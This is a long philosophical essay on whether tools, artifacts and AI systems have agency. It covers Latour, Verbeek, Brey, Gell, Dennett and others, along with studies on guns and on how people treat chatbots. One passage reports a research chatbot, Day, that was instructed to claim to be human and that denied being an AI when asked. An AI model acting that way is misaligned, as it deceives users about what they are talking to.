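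Bryson has a good reply about moral agency. She defines responsibility as something that a society's moral agents assign to each other to uphold that society. If she is right, whether a program is a moral agent is partly up to people, just as Searle's five-dollar bill is money because people accept it as money. The bad consequences of treating a program as a moral agent are then a proper reason to decide that it isn't one, and it would be foolish to hold something responsible if no penalty can affect it.

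Such a decision couldn't settle whether software selects its actions for their effects, and Bryson doesn't suggest that it could. She counts any "vector of change" as an agent, including a chemical one, so she accepts that machines can have causal agency. Schmitz and Bryson call the choice between tool and moral subject a false dichotomy. They compare AI to the rules and hierarchy of an office, which shape what officials do but can't themselves be blamed.

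### Whether we need to call it an agent

Holtgrave, a philosopher at the University of Halle, concedes more than Rehak or Margaryan does. He accepts that we could define some non-human kind of agency that AI has, but asks what we gain by using it when a human agent is already involved. If a painter puts bread in a toaster, we can say that the toaster toasted the bread. We can also say that the painter toasted it, and that description leaves nothing out.

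Holtgrave then imagines that the painter buys a robot that paints on instruction. It draws a single line well enough but often botches anything complicated. The painter learns to give more detailed instructions and, in time, knows what to expect from each. To the painter, using the robot is like using any other device. But a bystander who has watched the robot work later tells a friend in the gallery that the artist didn't really make the picture. Holtgrave thinks the bystander sees a second agent only because she lacks the painter's practical knowledge. If she had it, she would attribute any flaw in the picture to how the painter handled the robot.

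Holtgrave quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds the opposite view, that the human creates only the code and the algorithm is the "artistic" agent.

Holtgrave considers several objections to calling AI a tool. Current AI may be a black box, but a photographer doesn't need to understand the physics inside a camera to learn what pictures it will take. AI gives different results for the same input, but so do dice, and a person can throw dice on purpose. He also borrows from Martin Heidegger the idea that a thing is a tool because of its place among other tools and tasks. A hammer is for driving nails, which are for joining boards, which are for making walls. AI can have such a place too, however complicated its insides are, as when doctors use it to make a diagnosis and use the diagnosis to choose a treatment.

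Schmitz and Bryson start from the same idea, that a tool is bound to a purpose, but conclude that the notion of a tool fits AI less well as a few global providers sell increasingly general-purpose systems and present them as agentic. Holtgrave could answer that such a system acquires a purpose wherever somebody uses it.

A thing can have a purpose and still be an agent. Holtgrave raises the case of a labourer on a building site, who is both a tool in the builder's plans and an agent. He answers that nobody would explain a failed building by saying that the management had not learned how to use the labourer. That is true, but it suggests that practical knowledge doesn't determine whether something is an agent. A foreman may know a bricklayer so well that every wall comes out as planned, and the bricklayer is still an agent. Holtgrave applies his principle only to weaker kinds of agent, without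 quite explaining why a weak agent should stop being one when somebody understands it.

Practical knowledge of an AI agent may include knowledge of its aims. Someone who has mastered a ticket-buying program might know that it picks the cheapest seat unless told otherwise and tries another website if the first is down. Holtgrave asks for this kind of knowledge, but it describes what the program works towards and how it gets round obstacles. A programmer who has read every line of a chess program will also often predict its next move best by asking which move would help it win. Holtgrave accepts that such explanations can be useful but attributes their appeal mainly to ignorance, whereas in these cases they are part of the expert's understanding.

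Holtgrave's argument is most convincing when a person is closely involved in the work. An artist who makes two hundred attempts with an image program, changes the instructions each time and keeps one result can reasonably claim to have made the picture. Holtgrave suggests in a note that much of his reasoning would apply even to superintelligent AI, but this assumes that someone could learn to handle it as the painter handles the robot. Even with current AI, the argument is less convincing when people hand over the work entirely. If the office's mail program answers forty letters overnight, the sentence "the staff answered the letters" leaves out the program's part in answering them, which the staff would want to know about.

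## The case that person and tool act together

In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) argues that a person who picks up a gun becomes part of a new actor, made up of person and gun, and that this new actor does the shooting. He thinks that those who say guns kill people and those who say only people do make the same mistake of deciding what the gun and the person are before the person picks up the gun.

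Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides. Critics of guns claim that carrying one transforms a person, so that a man who would otherwise just have been angry may become a criminal, but none of them believes that guns fire themselves. The National Rifle Association can't deny that the gun contributes something. In its view, a gun makes killing quicker and less messy, but the man was already a good citizen or a criminal, and the gun never changes what he is trying to do.

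### Three possible outcomes

Latour starts with a man who is angry and wants revenge. Something stops him, perhaps that he isn't strong enough, so he makes a detour and gets a gun. Man and gun now form a composite agent, and Latour asks which goal it will pursue. He sees three possibilities:

- The man's goal survives. He meant to injure his enemy and he does, so the gun was only a tool.
- The gun's goal takes over. The man ends up doing what the gun is for, whatever he had in mind when he fetched it.
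- A new goal appears that neither had alone. The man only wanted to injure, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill.

A gun has a goal here only in a loose sense, and Latour notes that engineers would rather say "function". He thinks the third outcome is the most common, and he calls this drift in goals "translation". His example is not very good, because many guns are made for killing, so it looks like the second outcome. A clearer case might be a shopkeeper who buys a pistol for protection, practises at a range and after a year mostly wants to win competitions.

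In Latour's account, the gun changes too. A gun in a drawer becomes a gun in somebody's hand, pointed at a screaming person, and a sporting gun becomes a weapon. He concludes that "It is neither people nor guns that kill" and that everything involved must share responsibility for the action.

This is why Latour rejects both the idea that tools are neutral and the idea that machines are beyond human control. He associates the second idea with Heidegger, who thought that modern technology had made people into its instruments. Latour sees the two ideas as opposite versions of the same mistake, which is to treat one of the three outcomes as the only one. People who hold the first idea assume that using a tool leaves a person's goal unchanged, while those who hold the second assume that the person carries out the technology's goal unchanged.

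### Action as something an association does

Latour then claims more generally that action always belongs to an association of people and things. If a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and gets a banana with it, he insists on a plural verb, so the chimp plus the stick *reach* the banana. Likewise, people can't fly without aircraft, airports and ticket counters, and he says that the US Air Force flies, not its B-52 bombers. We can call one participant the prime mover, but we still need the others to explain what happened.

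Latour's best example is a speed bump on a university campus. A sign would rely on drivers' concern for the students, but the bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Latour suspects that, in France at least, the second concern is more common. The drivers' reason has changed, but the chancellor still gets the result she wanted. Latour uses the term "delegation" for the way the bump does the job of a policeman day and night, after the engineers who built it have left.

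These examples show that people do very little without things, and that a thing can change a person's reasons. It is harder to accept that the action belongs equally to all the participants. An air force can make a plan that no single officer wanted. But aircraft couldn't decide anything without people, while an air force that lost all its aircraft could still decide to order new ones.

The example of the man with the gun has a similar problem. If he now wants to kill, the desire is his. The gun may help explain why he has it, as a bottle of whisky might, but that doesn't mean the gun shares the desire.

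Latour would reply that this assumes humans exist separately from their tools, which he disputes. A gunner without a gun, he says, is still human but no longer a soldier. He holds that purposeful action belongs only to institutions that contain both humans and objects, not to either alone. The story about the gun supports only a much weaker claim. In his preface, he says that his work offers no new facts and isn't quite philosophy, that powerful arguments and detailed case studies would be better, and that most of his colleagues disagree with how he portrays their field.

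### Evidence on guns and behaviour

Latour gives no evidence that holding a gun changes what people want. Three decades earlier, the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage had tested a related idea on a hundred male students, in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (1967). Each student received either one or seven electric shocks, supposedly from another student who was grading his work, and could then give shocks in return. For some, a rifle and a revolver lay on the table next to the shock key. Others saw badminton racquets or nothing there.

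Men who had received seven shocks gave back about six on average when they sat beside guns, and between four and five when they sat beside racquets or an empty table. The guns made little difference to men who had received only one shock and so had little reason to be angry.

The groups were small, and some later researchers could not reproduce the result. A student who finds a revolver on a laboratory table may also guess what the experimenters hope to see. In *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals, and Aggressive Behavior*, Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman (2018) combined 78 studies, with 7,668 participants in total. On average, the presence of weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggressive behaviour, but did not clearly increase anger. Some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers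 allowed for journals' preference for positive results, and they concluded that the published studies tend to overestimate parts of the effect.

Even if the effect is real, it supports Latour only indirectly. The students in the original experiment never picked up the guns, so any change in them came from seeing a weapon rather than using one. Giving an extra shock or two is also very different from deciding to kill.

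In a much larger study of guns that people actually owned, *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (2020), David Studdert and colleagues followed 26.3 million adults for up to twelve years. None had an earlier record of acquiring a handgun, and 676,425 acquired one during the study. Of the whole group, 17,894 died by suicide, 6,691 of them with a firearm. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who didn't, and women who owned them at 7.2 times the rate of women who didn't. For suicides with a firearm, the ratios were about 8 for men and 35 for women.

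Studdert and colleagues could not assign guns at random, and they had no data on who was depressed or drinking heavily. Some people probably bought a gun because they already meant to die, which would help explain why the risk was highest immediately after the first purchase. But 52% of the owners' firearm suicides happened more than a year after that purchase. Owners also had no higher rate of suicide by other methods. One might expect a higher rate if owners were simply more suicidal than other people, though a person with a gun may have no reason to look for another method.

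The most natural explanation is that some people go through a crisis in which they want to die, and that those with a gun at hand are less likely to survive it. On this explanation the gun doesn't give anybody a new goal, so these deaths would fall under the first outcome in Latour's scheme, where the gun is only a tool. Yet many of these people might have lived without a gun, so it did far more than hasten deaths that would have happened anyway. Because Latour sorts cases by what happens to the goal, he pays little attention to things that change the result without changing the goal.

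### Verbeek on ultrasound

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives a better example of a technology that affects what people set out to do. His *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) describes the two scans that Dutch hospitals and midwives then offered to every pregnant woman. The first, at ten to twelve weeks, was used to date the pregnancy and help estimate the chance of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fetus's neck fold. The second, at twenty weeks, was used to check for defects of all kinds. Abortion was still legal at that point, under certain conditions, and remained so until the twenty-fourth week.

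Verbeek argues that an ultrasound scanner shapes how parents see the fetus rather than simply showing it to them. On the screen, a fetus a few centimetres long looks the size of a newborn and appears to float with no mother around it. The parents may learn its sex and start using a name, so they come to think of it as a person. The software also measures the fetus and estimates its risks, which makes it a patient.

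Above all, the scan turns the parents into people with a decision to make. The first scan gives only a probability. To be certain, they need an amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. For many couples, that risk was greater than the chance of Down's syndrome. If the test finds something, they must decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They can refuse the scan, but where nearly everyone has one, refusing is a decision too. Even a couple who only want to know the due date may end up watching the practitioner's face for signs of a problem.

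Verbeek infers that the parents' moral intentions arise from the relation between the parents, the scanner and the fetus. He concludes that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts".

Verbeek's evidence about what parents do after a scan is thin. He says the twenty-week scan appears to increase abortions for milder defects such as a harelip, but he cites only a newspaper report. He also says the pictures may discourage abortion by strengthening the parents' attachment. Some legislators seem to count on this. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* discusses laws that require women to be shown images of the fetus before an abortion, on the presumption that seeing it affects the decision. But Verbeek's main point doesn't depend on which effect is larger, because hardly any couple had to decide what to do about a harelip at twenty weeks before there were scans.

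### Objections to distributed agency

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, accept that technologies have enormous effects on people, some of them unforeseen, but deny that this makes technologies active. A man-made path through an Alpine valley directs walkers, but it isn't performing an action. An ultrasound scanner may change what parents believe about a fetus, but changing people's beliefs about a thing doesn't change what the thing is. They add that many people's moral judgements depend partly on what the Pope says, yet nobody concludes that these people and the Pope don't exist separately.

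Peterson returned to the subject in a symposium on Verbeek's later work, which Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Verbeek had written that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners help shape new experiences and therefore have a share in intentionality, meaning a mind's directedness towards the world. Peterson replaced the devices in this passage with "mountains". The Matterhorn also gives climbers experiences they couldn't have without it, so if the argument works for thermometers, it works for mountains too. Hardly anyone, however, thinks a mountain is part of a moral agent.

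In the same symposium, Ibo van de Poel, who works on the ethics of technology at Delft, pointed out that even if a person and a scanner together have moral agency, it doesn't follow that the scanner has any. In the same way, my being able to think doesn't show that my leg can. This objection is hard to answer, and it counts against any argument that infers what a thing does from what the composite agent containing it does.

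Peterson and Spahn themselves defend the weak neutrality thesis, which says that artifacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible for their effects, but sometimes affect the moral evaluation of an action. They imagine a terrorist who presses a red button on a suitcase. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains a small atomic bomb, and nothing happens if it is empty. His intention is the same in both cases, but if consequences matter at all, what he does is far worse in the first.

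"Neutrality" is a slightly misleading name for this thesis, because the suitcase has no bearing on whether artifacts embody values. Most of Pitt's critics could accept the thesis too.

### A middle position

The philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers wanted to give things a larger role without making them agents. Their 2009 article "Artefacts without Agency" examines how a thing changes an "action scheme", the set of actions open to a person or group in a situation, together with how attractive each one is. With a mobile phone, a man working abroad who once had no way to reach his mother can call her every Sunday, and perhaps he now ought to. On this view, designers are responsible for what they make possible and tempting, as well as for their own actions.

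Peterson and Spahn object that a mere possibility can't make a situation better. If engineers invented a source of safe, clean energy that we knew nobody would ever use, the world would be no better for it. They also think that only actions can be morally right or wrong, not sets of possible actions. Natural events also change people's options. A new volcanic island affects the choices of a sailor on the way to Athens just as a faster yacht does, so Illies and Meijers haven't explained what is special about technology.

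The example of unused energy refutes the principle that an extra good option always improves a situation. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an action scheme, which also covers how attractive an option is. A loaded gun in a bedside drawer makes one terrible action very easy at the worst moment, and the Californian figures suggest how much that can matter. Peterson and Spahn would rather say that leaving the gun there was wrong, but either description gives the owner a reason to lock it up.

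### Brey's moral factors

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Philip Brey (2014), a colleague of Verbeek's at Twente, asks what we gain and lose by calling things moral agents. He starts from the usual philosophical conception, which sets three conditions, none of which a lawnmower meets. A moral agent can reason about right and wrong and act on the result, other people expect it to behave morally, and it is accountable when it doesn't.

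Brey agrees with Latour that moral theorists had overlooked physical objects, and that a speed bump and a police officer can enforce the same rule. But we can change what a speed bump does only by digging it up or rebuilding it, while with an officer we can also argue, plead or complain. Calling both of them agents hides this difference and blurs the distinction between reasons and causes. A car slows down because traffic planners intended speed bumps to have that effect, not because the speed bump intended it.

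He therefore proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps bring about a morally important result or influences how people behave. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, while a pothole that slows cars just as well is an accidental one. Oil on the road is a negative factor, and an intentional one if somebody poured it there. People can be factors too, but only people bear responsibility.

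This answers Peterson's point about mountains better than Verbeek does. The Matterhorn can be a factor in a climber's death, but nobody intended it to be, so it differs from a badly made rope even though neither is an agent.

Brey's vocabulary also suits a practical case that Abeles (2020) describes in *A Feel for Things*. A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, imitate automatic fire. American regulators at first classed it as a machine-gun part and ordered its inventor to surrender his stock. Redesigned versions later went on sale for $99 without restriction, and a gunman used such devices in the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. According to Abeles, the redesign was possible because the manufacturer argued that the device had no agency of its own. Abeles follows Latour in thinking that device and shooter together have abilities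 that neither has separately. That seems right, but a regulator could act on it without a theory of composite agents, by asking how fast a rifle fires when somebody uses it with the device attached.

### Verbeek's reply

Verbeek answered in Selinger's symposium that his critics were attacking a belief that hardly anyone who studies the moral significance of things holds. He agreed that things in themselves don't have moral agency, but added that "neither do humans". In his view, moral agency comes from people and things interacting, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two has it. FutureLearn's *Can there be ethics in things?* summarizes his position as the claim that this type of agency could not exist if either the human or the thing were missing.

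Verbeek also distanced himself from Latour, who treats people and things symmetrically. Verbeek wants to keep the distinction between them and denies only that they are radically separate. People can step back from a technology's influence and take a stance towards it, and for Verbeek freedom is this ability. Expectant parents, for example, can use the scan only to learn the due date, or refuse it. He therefore thinks his account makes people more responsible, because designers who know that a scanner will create decisions can design it with those decisions in mind.

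The reply answers the charge that Verbeek would blame cars for accidents, but it also gives up most of what made his position surprising. If the scanner is not an agent, and only the parents can reflect on its influence, then its contribution looks very much like that of a moral factor. Verbeek still claims that humans don't have moral agency by themselves either, but here he seems to confuse what an ability depends on with what has the ability. A violinist needs a violin to play a concerto, but the violin has no part in deciding how fast to play it. Designers can also learn from Brey's account everything Verbeek wants them to learn, without redefining agency.

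### The kind of agency the argument supports

Speed bumps, scanners and handguns have causal agency. Defenders of the tool view can concede this, as Peterson and Spahn do, but the concession is significant if a thing can sometimes change even what people want.

None of these things has goal-directed agency, because none chooses what it does. A speed bump jolts an ambulance as hard as it jolts a reckless student, even if the jolt kills a patient. Latour says he doesn't mean to extend subjectivity to things, so his claim also differs from attributed agency, where people treat a thing as though it had a mind.

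The combination of person and thing is more complicated. A man with a gun will aim again if he misses, so the pair selects its actions for their effects and acts on beliefs and desires, but only through the man. One could still call the pair an agent, and this may help predict what it will do, since a man with a gun can carry out plans that an unarmed man would have to drop. Calling the pair morally responsible in addition to the man is much less plausible, because there is nobody else in it to blame or persuade.

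The office's mail program might be a different kind of partner. If it chooses which letters to answer first and changes its approach when one goes unanswered, then both the person and the program are selecting actions, and what they do together may depend on both their choices, as a committee's decision depends on its members' choices. We can't use Latour's argument to determine whether the program can really select actions, because by his standard even a gun is an actor.

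## The case that people give a system agency by treating it as alive

The staff who wonder what the office's mail program will think of things may be helping to make it an agent. Some anthropologists and philosophers hold that a thing enters social life when people talk to it, look after it, blame it and expect things of it, and that being an agent largely means having such a place in social life. Unlike Latour's argument, which starts from what a person and a thing do together, this one starts from how people treat the thing, so it can apply even to objects that never move.

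Someone who argues this way may mean any of the following:

- People feel that the thing acts.
- People behave as though it acts, so it has some of the effects that an agent would have.
- The thing becomes an agent because people treat it as one.

The evidence is very good for the claim about feeling and fairly good for the claim about behaviour. But both claims could be true of something that isn't an agent, so the claim that treating a system as alive gives it agency needs separate support.

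### Gell on dolls, cars and idols

The anthropologist Alfred Gell, in *Art and Agency* (1998), imagines a girl in a lifeboat who would never throw her doll overboard, even to save her bossy elder brother. He thinks adults are much the same. His family called their Toyota Olly, and he thought it considerate because it broke down only when that caused little trouble. If it broke down at night, far from home, he would blame the car and not the garage. He admits that this is bizarre, but thinks almost all car owners do something like it.

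Gell says that an anthropologist should describe the ideas of agency that people live by, even if no philosopher could defend them. He doesn't believe that cars have intentions, but he treats agency as a relation rather than a permanent feature of a thing. When his car strands him, the car is the agent and he is the "patient", the one acted on. When he kicks it, the roles reverse. Gell's primary agents have intentions and carry them out through secondary agents such as dolls, cars and works of art, which he insists really are agents too.

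Gell's best examples are religious images. In ancient Egypt, a priest opened the god's shrine every morning, sprinkled the small wooden image with water, dressed it, painted it, and set bread, beef, geese and wine before it. Gell argues that the priest was not pretending. By feeding the image, the priest included it in a social exchange and so gave it the role of an agent, although it never moved.

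People can also make an image seem alive by suggesting that something inside it thinks. Gell imagines a smooth stone sphere that worshippers believe has a mind. Nothing about the stone suggests a mind until somebody drills two holes in it, which look like eyes and imply an inside. Gell also describes a Sri Lankan ceremony in which a craftsman brings a statue of the Buddha to life by painting its eyes. He works over his shoulder with a mirror because the statue's gaze is supposed to be dangerous. Afterwards his own gaze is supposed to be dangerous too, so he leaves blindfolded and uncovers his eyes in front of something he can strike with a sword.

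In *Art and agency, a reassessment*, Layton objects that Gell defines agents as those who start things happening through will or intention. By that definition, art objects can only extend the agency of the people who make or use them. Gell had compared art objects to the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia, and he regarded those mines as parts of the soldiers. Layton replies that far fewer Cambodians would have shattered limbs if the soldiers had buried pictures of the Mona Lisa instead.

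Layton's joke points to an important difference between mines and idols. A mine injures people who don't know it is there, while an idol affects only people who respond to it or whose neighbours do. If everyone forgot what the Egyptian image was, it would be just a doll-sized piece of painted wood.

### Moving shapes and polite computers

People need very little encouragement to see agents. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. When they asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about people, and many told a story in which the large triangle was a bully.

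The film is good evidence that people feel that things act. It also shows that this feeling is weak evidence about the things themselves, because the shapes had no goals and Heider and Simmel had planned every movement.

At Stanford in the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues tested whether people behave socially towards computers. In one experiment, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the lesson on the same computer gave kinder ratings than those who used a different one, much as people do when a teacher asks them in person how the class went. The participants were used to computers and denied that they would ever be polite to one. Reeves and Nass concluded that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, and researchers came to call this idea "computers are social actors".

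This experiment supports the claim about behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone believed the computer had feelings. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023, participants no longer treated the computer as they would a person. She suggested that people may treat technology like a person only while it is new to them. New technology today would include chatbots, which also answer far more fluently than any computer could in the 1990s.

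### A month with a chatbot called Day

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it over several weeks. On average, each participant exchanged 168 messages with Day in about nine sessions. The participants knew Day was an AI, although it had instructions to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI and asked if she was feeling all right.

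Before each session, one language model read everything the participant had said so far and wrote a profile of them, along with goals for the next conversation. A second model then talked with the participant. In some weeks its instructions were to stay on a subject and dig deeper, and in others to follow the participant's lead, change topics and get bored. Eighteen of the 22 participants talked with both versions. In interviews afterwards, the researchers went through each participant's own chats with them, then some of other people's, and finally revealed the profile, the goals and the instructions.

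Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have an agenda of its own. Twelve acted on its suggestions. One man went to a bookshop with his girlfriend after Day proposed it, and others stopped mid-chat to meditate. Another participant stopped feeding it nonsense because it felt like being mean to somebody. When the researchers revealed how Day worked, eleven people became more sceptical about moments when it had seemed to learn. But sixteen still thought it had adapted to them, and participants continued to say that Day "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on".

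Yun and colleagues conclude that agency emerges between a person and a chatbot as they talk, rather than belonging to either alone. Their results show that people felt the chatbot, Day, was acting and changed their own behaviour in response. The results are much weaker evidence that Day became an agent through the conversations, because the researchers analysed what people said about Day in interviews. The researchers counted a remark as AI agency even if the participant merely acknowledged that Day had suggested something. They also had a category for shared agency from the start, so the finding that agency is shared partly reflects how they sorted the remarks. They did not compare Day with other chatbots, and their participants were mostly young and well educated.

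The participants who sensed an agenda were also right in a way. Day did have goals for each conversation, which another model had written and the software had added to its prompt, so these people had noticed something already in the system. Others were mistaken, including one who thought Day had learned not to dig deeper, when the version they were talking to never dug deeper with anyone. Both kinds of impression could feel equally convincing during a chat, so we need a way to tell them apart that doesn't rely on the feeling.

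### Dennett's test

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from how its makers designed it to work, or by taking what he called the intentional stance. To take this stance, we assume that the thing has beliefs and desires, work out what they should be in its situation, and predict that it will act on them sensibly. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win.

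Dennett held that if we can reliably predict what something does by assuming it has beliefs and desires, it really does have them, and there is no deeper fact to discover. He also required that the assumption help us predict things we couldn't predict just as well without it, so people can't create an agent just by choosing to see one. His example of something that fails this test was the lectern in a lecture hall. We could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. But we already knew it would stay there, so the supposition doesn't help us predict anything more.

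The lectern example is a good answer to one of Gell's arguments. Gell retells the story of the founder of a Hindu reform movement who, at fourteen, had to watch over an image of the god Shiva for a night. A mouse ran over the image, the god did nothing, and the boy concluded that this could not be Shiva. Gell replies that Shiva, the model of an ascetic, may have intended to keep still, and that no physical test could prove otherwise. That is true, but supposing that the image intends to keep still gives us no new predictions about it. Gell compares the image to the Life Guards in London, who sit motionless while tourists bother their horses. But we can predict a great deal about a guardsman from his beliefs and desires, including that he will go off duty when his shift ends and complain about the tourists.

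In *From Interiority to Interaction*, Tamura discusses a similar case from the anthropologist Fabio Gygi. At a community meeting in Japan, a robot dog walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and then went straight through it. Its owner rushed over to rescue it and put the incident down to its mischievous character, though an engineer might have blamed the sensors. Tamura adds that without the rescue people would have seen only a malfunction. On this view, people personify a thing "as, when, and because" they socialize with it, rather than first deciding that it is a person.

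This may well be how the owner came to see the dog as mischievous, but it doesn't show whether the owner was right. We could find out by watching the dog. If its sensors can't detect paper, it will go through any paper screen, even in an empty room, whereas a mischievous dog should behave differently when somebody is there to tease.

Many philosophers think that Dennett attributes beliefs to too many things. John Searle, for instance, held that a program may behave as if it understood something without understanding anything. They may be right, in which case a chess program that passes Dennett's test still has no intentional agency. But the test at least separates things that adjust their actions to reach a result from things that merely remind us of people. A chess program counters threats to its king whether its opponent thinks of it as a rival or as a calculator. On Dennett's view, treating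 a thing as an agent can show that it is one, but its behaviour must already have the pattern that makes the treatment succeed.

In 2023 Dennett also warned against companies making "counterfeit people", because even experts can hardly avoid taking the intentional stance towards a program that talks sensibly.

### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel on who counts

Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Holtgrave quotes as calling an algorithm the artistic agent, argues in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) that we should worry less about what machines really are and more about how they appear to us and how their appearance influences us. He leaves open whether robots have minds, but thinks people are justified in ascribing a "virtual" moral agency to machines that seem similar to themselves.

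Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel have developed this idea into a general theory of moral standing, which is what a being has if it deserves moral consideration. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2026), they argue that in our dealings with others we first decide who counts, and afterwards "find" the properties, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, that seem to justify the decision. Most people assume that we should look for those properties first and then decide how to treat the being. Gunkel writes in *Robot rights* that we inevitably divide others into those who are worthy of consideration and mere things to use.

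They also argue that we can never be certain what goes on inside a robot, or even inside another person. *Towards a social-relational approach* therefore doesn't require such knowledge and instead considers the features that a robot appears to have within a particular relationship and society.

This theory often describes people's behavior accurately. Slave owners, for example, had little trouble finding supposed defects in the people they owned. But the example is also a problem for the theory, because the obvious reason the owners were wrong is that enslaved people could think and suffer, whatever anyone said about them. If these properties are only the result of how people treat each other, it is harder to explain what the owners failed to see. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could answer that enslaved people had relationships of their own, and that the owners' view of them should never have been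 the one that counted. That would still leave open why some relationships reveal a being's standing better than others.

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) makes this objection about machines. Our ways of relating to others are often mistaken, and companies deliberately design social AI to evoke moral responses, so we need a further reason to think a response is appropriate. Day's designers, for example, told it to say that it was bored.

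Moral standing also differs from agency. A newborn deserves a great deal of consideration but can't do much and isn't responsible for anything. Even if people could give a robot moral standing by caring about it, this wouldn't enable it to plan or act for reasons.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, apply the relational idea to agency. They argue that agency is always something one party attributes to another, never a property an individual has. In Samoan, for instance, the grammar of a sentence can give clues about whom the speaker regards as an agent. They therefore consider it nonsensical to say that AI systems have more agency than before. They prefer to ask when people start treating a system as an agent that can answer for what it does, a process sociologists call the social licensing of agency. Like Bryson, they worry that talk of AI agency helps companies escape blame.

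This is a reasonable account of moral agency, which depends partly on what people agree to hold each other responsible for. It is less convincing for the other things people mean by "agency". A ticket-buying program that tries another website when the first is down will do so whether or not anybody regards it as an agent. It would be better at reaching its goal if it could also get round a declined payment, and worse if it stopped at the first error message. Timaite and Castelle may prefer not to call this ability agency, but it comes in degrees, and we would need some other word for it.

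### Duan on extending awareness into a chatbot

Simon Duan, a technology specialist who works for the British government, suggests that people bring chatbots to life by lending them some of their own consciousness. In an essay for Scientific American, *AI isn’t conscious—but we may be bringing it to life*, he compares chatbots to video game characters. When he plays Grand Theft Auto, the driver he controls becomes an extension of him, while the other characters follow their scripts. Duan thinks a chatbot is ordinarily like the scripted characters but may become more like the driver when a user feels a bond with it. He would rather ask whether users are extending their consciousness into the chatbot than whether the chatbot is conscious.

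People can have experiences of this kind. Tamura describes remote-controlled androids whose operators, once they were used to the controls, reacted to a poke in the android's cheek as though somebody had touched them. But the operators were moving the android themselves, and Duan's driver turns left because Duan presses a button. Chatbot users don't control the replies in this way. They send a message and wait to see what comes back, so the chatbot is much more like the characters that Duan doesn't control. People who feel close to a chatbot also usually say that it understands them, which makes it sound like a separate person.

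Duan also defends our habit of seeing human traits in other things, because it can lead to discoveries. Jane Goodall gave chimpanzees names and interpreted their behaviour in human terms, and she found that they used tools. This is a good defence of the habit, but it doesn't support the idea that people bring chatbots to life. Goodall's sympathy helped her notice an ability the chimpanzees already had, as Dennett's test would lead us to expect.

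Duan argues that if consciousness in AI can't appear without human participation, machines won't awaken by themselves and develop their own aims. He thinks a rebellion is unlikely unless people deliberately build machines to rebel, and that the real risks lie in human misuse. He accepts a version of the agency-from-use view but still reaches the tool view's conclusion about danger. The two fit together quite well, because a machine that is alive only through its user can't independently oppose anyone.

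Duan's argument works only if a machine needs consciousness to pursue a goal against people's wishes. Duan gives no reason to think so, and a chess program pursues such a goal without consciousness, in a small way, every time it plays. Day's instructions were to persist, so it kept returning to subjects that its users were trying to leave. It would have done the same with a user who felt no bond with it. Duan may be right that chatbots have no consciousness except what people bring to them, but we can infer little from that about what they might do.

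### What acceptance can create

Searle's five-dollar bill is the most promising comparison for the view that treating something as an agent makes it one. The bill really is money because people accept it as money. Similarly, a woman becomes president because enough people accept that winning the election makes her president, and she can then sign laws and command an army. Perhaps acceptance can make a program an agent in the same way.

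Treating a program as alive can certainly give it status. Courts already treat companies as legal persons that can own property and be sued, and a legislature could extend this to software. It can also give a program influence, such as a veto if the staff agree that nobody may send a letter the mail program has rejected. Influence can also grow without any agreement. An essay in The Philosophical Salon argues that language models have no real preferences, but their constant helpfulness leads people to confide in them and follow the next step they propose. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may take its advice, grieve when the company changes it and be reluctant to switch it off.

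All of these powers consist in what other people do. A president commands an army only as long as soldiers obey her, and their acceptance is enough to give her that power. Her skill at the piano doesn't depend on acceptance, so she would play no better if the whole country agreed that she was a gifted pianist.

People can't give a statue eyesight by agreeing that it can see, just as they can't make someone able to play the piano by agreeing that he can. Once a craftsman in Sri Lanka has painted a Buddha statue's eyes, worshippers may bring it flowers and feel that it is looking at them. But if somebody replaced the flowers with plastic ones during the night, the statue would not notice. A believer might say that the Buddha still sees the flowers. She would presumably mean that he is the kind of being who sees such things, not that he sees because she and her neighbours have agreed that he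 does. Neither she nor a sceptic would accept that their agreement gives the statue sight.

So treating a thing as alive can add to its causal agency, since a statue that people kneel to affects the world more than one in a crate. It can also supply the part of moral agency that depends on people being willing to hold the thing responsible. It can't supply goal-directed or intentional agency, because these depend on how the thing itself selects its actions. Gell might accept this, since he says that he isn't offering a philosophical definition of agency and that even the girl doesn't think her doll is an agent like a human being.

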